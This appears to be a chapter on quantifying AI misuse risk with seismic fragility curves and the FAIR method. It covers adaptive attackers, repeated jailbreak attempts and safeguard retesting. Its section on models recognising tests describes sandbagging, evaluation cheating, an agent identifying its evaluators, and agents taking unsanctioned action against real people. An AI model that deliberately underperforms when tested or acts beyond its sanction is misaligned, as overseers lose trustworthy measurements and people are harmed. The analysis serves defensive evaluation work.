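The developer's margin of 14 hours holds only if attackers, safeguards and models behave after release as they did in the tests. They may not, because attackers choose where to strike and try again after failing, developers change their safeguards often, and a model may behave differently during a test. A seismic engineer can usually make a similar assumption, because where an earthquake strikes does not depend on which building is weakest, a steel tank keeps nearly the same strength from year to year, and shaking has the same effect on a shake table as at a plant.

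### Attackers choose the weakest path

Experts on terrorism have argued for years about whether the kind of risk assessment used for nuclear plants can handle an enemy who makes choices. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Homeland Security produced a computer tool that assessed the risk from 28 biological agents terrorists might release. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions, much as seismologists supply frequencies of shaking. In 2008 the U.S. National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, called this a fundamental problem. It wrote that the chance of an intelligent adversary picking a given plan "should be an output of analysis, not an input", and recommended that nobody base decisions on the tool until the department had corrected it.

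Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the older approach, arguing that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from natural hazards in this respect. Brown and Cox (2011) answered with a counterexample in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Attackers have the resources for one of two plans, A with a 30% chance of success or B with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

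An ordinary assessment predicts that attackers will choose plan B, so the defender protects heavily against B. But attackers may find out whether B will work before they choose, and they will then switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. The table gives the expected deaths under Brown and Cox's assumptions. In the last row, attackers choose A if both plans would work.

| What attackers can find out first | Protect heavily against B | Protect lightly against both |
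|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox recommend a robust decision, meaning the one with the least bad worst case. Here that is light protection against both plans, although it leads to 60,000 extra deaths if the attackers learn nothing.

Ezell and a co-author replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers have, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the general claim, but their example does not show how often ordinary assessments mislead, and the ordinary answer is correct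 in its first row.

Most of this criticism undermines the estimates of how many attempts occur and what share goes to each model or product, which the analyst had treated as inputs. It does not affect the failure curves, because a curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone makes it, whatever their reason.

Test results that mix different kinds of attackers can make the easier attack look harder. In an invented example from Brown and Cox, attack A has succeeded in 46% of attempts and attack B in 11%, so strengthening the defence against A looks sensible. But elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers 5% with A and 10% with B. B is easier for both groups, and only looks harder because the elite attackers nearly always chose A. If stronger defences against A push elite attackers toward B, their success rate will almost double. A developer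 could make this mistake by pooling experts' results on one product with beginners' results on another, which is one more reason to draw a separate curve for each level of skill.

People who misuse AI can easily send a few test requests to each company's model, or practise in private on an open-weight one, before they commit themselves. The developer should therefore expect to be in the lower rows of the table.

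Shares that shift whenever a safeguard changes are the sign that attackers' choices are making the model inaccurate. For example, misuse of the chat app falls after a safeguard upgrade, while misuse of the programming interface rises. In the earlier example of 100 intruders, this switching cancelled the whole benefit of a better classifier.

To repair the model, the analyst can calculate the shares instead of assuming them, by working out each type of attacker's best remaining route under each possible upgrade. One of the three alternatives the National Research Council proposed works this way. The defender invests openly, the attacker responds to what is visible, and the defender then reacts to the attack. The National Academies text of the review also recommends red teams that try to win for the adversary, because they show how defenders respond to each move. For an AI developer, that means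 paying some testers to reach the harmful result by any route they like, instead of assigning each tester a safeguard to break.

Both repairs need a list of the routes an attacker could take. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A robust decision depends on this list, because its worst case covers only the listed routes.

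Publishing results can also change them. Attackers may avoid the plans a developer ranks as most likely, assuming it has prepared for them, which makes the ranking wrong. Or they may try whichever plan the developer rates easiest, which makes the ranking accurate even if it was poorly founded. To limit this, the developer could publish its overall margin and show the curves for each route only to regulators.

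### Attempts repeat

An attacker can send a second request within a second, whereas shaking at the invented site exceeds 0.5 g about once in 33,000 years, so the tank will hardly ever face a second severe test. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is too high if the attempts share a cause of failure. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance each time, or that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. In the second case, repeating a request doesn't change the result.

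Real results lie somewhere between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is then approximately

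1 − K × N^(−α)

K is a constant, and α depends on how many requests have a chance of success close to zero. The smaller α is, the more slowly the chance of success rises with repeated attempts. The middle column of the next table uses this model with an average chance of 1% and an α of 0.1.

| Tries per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Chances vary, α = 0.1 | One request in 100 always works |
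|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 1% |

A test that tries each request once cannot distinguish between these columns, and it can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, and the one that did worse on the first try was ahead by the fifteenth.

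If later tries break a smaller share of the remaining requests than earlier ones, that is a sign that the tries are not independent. When tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, each extra try reduces the share of unbroken requests by a constant factor. In Feng and colleagues' model, each tenfold increase in tries reduces it by a constant factor, so the unbroken share plotted against the number of tries is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

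The repair is to repeat each request many times, keep the results separate for each request, and fit α. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. Suppose the hypothetical developer's testers break 20% of requests within 100 tries. The formula for 1,000 tries is

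1 − (1 − 0.20) × (100 / 1,000)^α

which gives 36% if α is 0.1 and 68% if α is 0.4. The fitted α applies only to the requests, attack method and model in the test, so the developer has to fit it again when any of them changes.

The developer's curve, plotted against hours of effort, already includes one attacker's repeated tries, so an analyst who multiplies them in again will count them twice.

Developers can also limit the number of tries, a defence that no building has. In the middle column, banning an account after 10 tries instead of 100 would cut an attacker's chance of success per account from 22% to 7%. The benefit shrinks if attackers can easily open new accounts, so the analyst needs to estimate how long that takes, as in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

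### Curves go out of date

Corrosion weakens a steel tank over decades, and inspectors can track the damage, but a classifier can change in an afternoon, and attack methods improve even while it stays the same. With open-weight models, attackers can also alter the safeguard itself. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering dangerous data out of the training of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning (further training by someone who has downloaded the model) might undo it.

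The label on a failure curve should therefore include the version of the model behind the safeguard, the best attack tools the testers had, and an expiry date, in addition to the attacker's skill and effort and the safeguard's version and test dates.

The analyst can calculate the expiry date from how fast attacks improve. The invented classifier has a median time to break of 25 hours and a beta R of 1.0, so an attacker with 10 hours has an 18% chance of breaking it. Suppose new attack methods halve the median every six months, and the developer's plans allow for a chance of up to 30%. The chance reaches 30% when the median falls to 17 hours, after about 3.4 months, so the developer should retest within three months. The halving time is a guess until the developer has tested one unchanged version on at least two dates.

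A small retest can show whether a full one is necessary. If ten new testers spend 10 hours each on the classifier, about two should break it if nothing has changed and about four if the median has halved. If the curve is refitted whenever four or more testers succeed, the retest would catch a halving about 65% of the time and raise a false alarm about 9% of the time. The retest takes 100 hours of expert work, compared with up to 240 for the original six tests.

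Some events should prompt a retest regardless of the date, including a change to the classifier or the model, the publication of a new universal jailbreak, and a serious case of misuse. The National Research Council similarly argued that after a first terrorist attack, every assumption and parameter in the assessment would change, and the old analysis would no longer apply.

Patching a safeguard makes it harder to retest. Suppose a developer blocks four attack methods that testers found against its classifier, then runs the same four again. All of them fail, and the classifier looks much stronger, but the developer has learned only that the patches work. New testers who start from scratch can show whether the classifier is harder to break in general. Rerunning the old methods is still useful for catching updates that reopen a weakness.

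Errors that drift with the test date are the sign of an outdated curve. Recent testers break the safeguard consistently sooner, or consistently later, than the curve predicts. Outsiders who test through a public product often cannot tell whether the safeguard or the attacks have changed, so developers should publish a new version number whenever they alter a safeguard.

### Models may recognise a test

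The load in a seismic test is a recorded ground motion that is the same every time an engineer plays it back. In an AI test, the load is a model that may be able to work out that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had put in a sandbox, a closed computing environment for testing. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

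Neither finding shows sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on dangerous tasks. But a model that can recognise a test could behave differently in one. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, so any resulting measurement error would grow with capability and be largest where the risk is highest.

Suppose a model has a true cyber horizon of 8 hours, which gives it a 50% chance of reaching the valuable machines. If it recognises 60% of the tests and deliberately fails half of those, its measured success rate is 35% and its apparent horizon is 5.4 hours. If it recognises 90% of the tests and deliberately fails all of those, its measured success rate is 5% and its apparent horizon is 1.5 hours.

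A model that recognises tests can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Refusal training B fails 24% of the time with a 32-hour model. If the model recognises 60% of the test conversations as tests and refuses every request in them, testers measure a failure rate of about 10%. With B's beta of 1.0, the analyst would then estimate its median at 117 hours instead of 64, and its HCLPF at 11 hours instead of 6. Running more tests of the same kind would not reduce the error.

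Signs of this problem include a model scoring lower than a weaker predecessor, refusing more often in artificial tests than in realistic ones, or mentioning the test in its written reasoning. A jump in score after brief training on a few worked examples is another sign, though it could also mean that the original testers prompted the model badly. Either way, the analyst should use the higher score.

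The best available fix is to combine several imperfect checks. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging with an auditing game, in which one team hides underperformance in models and another tries to find it. Developers can build tests from real, anonymised conversations and compare refusal rates in tests with those in ordinary use. Any remaining uncertainty should widen the band only toward higher capability and weaker safeguards.

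Making an evaluation realistic can conflict with keeping it safe. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it described new security measures for its evaluations. Stricter isolation is sensible, but it could help an agent recognise that it is being tested.

### What the FAIR method offers

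Computer security already has a method that compares an attacker's strength with a defence's strength. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates a company's losses from cyberattacks and other incidents as a frequency and a size. To get the frequency, the analyst multiplies the number of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds, which FAIR calls vulnerability or susceptibility. The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, an industry standard, defines it as

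vulnerability = P(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat capability is the force an attacker can apply, including skill, time and resources. Resistance strength is the force the defence can withstand. The analyst gives a range for each. A computer then repeatedly draws one value from each range and counts how often the attacker's is higher.

In FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), vulnerability is the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength. If threat capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 90 on a 100-point scale, and resistance strength anywhere from 60 to 80, vulnerability is 40%. A fragility curve F(a) gives the probability that a component's capacity is below a load a. If load and capacity are independent, averaging F(a) over the distribution of loads gives P(load > capacity), which is FAIR's vulnerability. FAIR calculates this average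 directly, but keeping the curve, as the seismic method does, lets an analyst change the mix of attackers without estimating the defence again.

Attackers and earthquakes are also measured on different kinds of scale. FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* explains that an attacker's capability and a defence's resistance need a common scale, like a weight on a rope and the rope's strength. But according to The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, information security has no scale of force as well defined as the pounds per square inch used for ropes. FAIR instead uses percentiles of the attacker population, so a resistance strength of 70 means that the defence should stop 70% of attackers.

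Percentiles are a poor measure of attackers' capability when all attackers improve together. Suppose better AI doubles every attacker's capability, which has a spread of 1.0 on the log scale. The attackers' ranks do not change, so threat capability still runs from the 40th to the 90th percentile. But a classifier that used to stop attackers up to the 70th percentile now stops them only up to the 43rd. Recalculating the whole range of resistance strength this way raises the vulnerability from 40% to about 90%, while an analyst who kept the old range would still report 40%. A time horizon avoids this problem because it measures ability against tasks instead of other attackers.

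FAIR handles attackers' decisions better than the seismic method does. It splits the number of attempts into how often attackers encounter a target and how likely they are to act when they do. That likelihood depends on the gain and effort they expect and the risk of being caught, so an analyst can include deterrence, which a hazard curve leaves out. However, FAIR also assumes that its risk factors are independent, and attackers who seek out weak targets violate that assumption.

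Experience with FAIR suggests that capability and resistance are hard to estimate separately. The Open Group reports that analysts often struggle to think of an attacker's capability as a percentile and tend to focus on the worst case. Its risk analysis standard advises them to estimate the frequency of losses directly where they can, because estimating the lower-level factors can be more abstract and difficult without improving the analysis. The FAIR Institute's chart *The FAIR Model* (2017) includes threat capability and resistance strength, but the one-page chart in its *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) leaves these out and stops at susceptibility, perhaps only to save space.

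The Open Group makes an exception when defences have changed or when the analyst wants to compare possible defences. AI developers are usually in one of these situations, so they can rarely avoid the more detailed estimate. But unlike most FAIR users, they can pay people to attack a safeguard and measure how often it fails.

From early on, the main complaint about FAIR has been its lack of evidence. *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), a post on the security blog TaoSecurity, went through a worked example about an office cleaning crew and a password on a sticky note, and counted each rating as another guess. A second post, *More Thoughts on FAIR* (2007), contrasted this with an early reactor safety study that had combined expert judgement with historical evidence from the nuclear and other industries. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) still builds on FAIR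 as one of the most established methods of its kind, but notes that FAIR lacks a complete procedure for collecting an organisation's data and for choosing and validating probability distributions.

Jones, who created FAIR, has a different explanation for why some organisations gave it up. In *Attacking FAIR*, he blames attempts to analyse everything at once, a search for perfect data, and reports that gave executives too much detail or unexplained numbers. He has an interest in defending his method, but his advice to start with one specific decision suits the hypothetical developer. It could first use its curves to decide whether to upgrade the classifier before the next release, then compare the predicted failure rate with what testers find afterwards.
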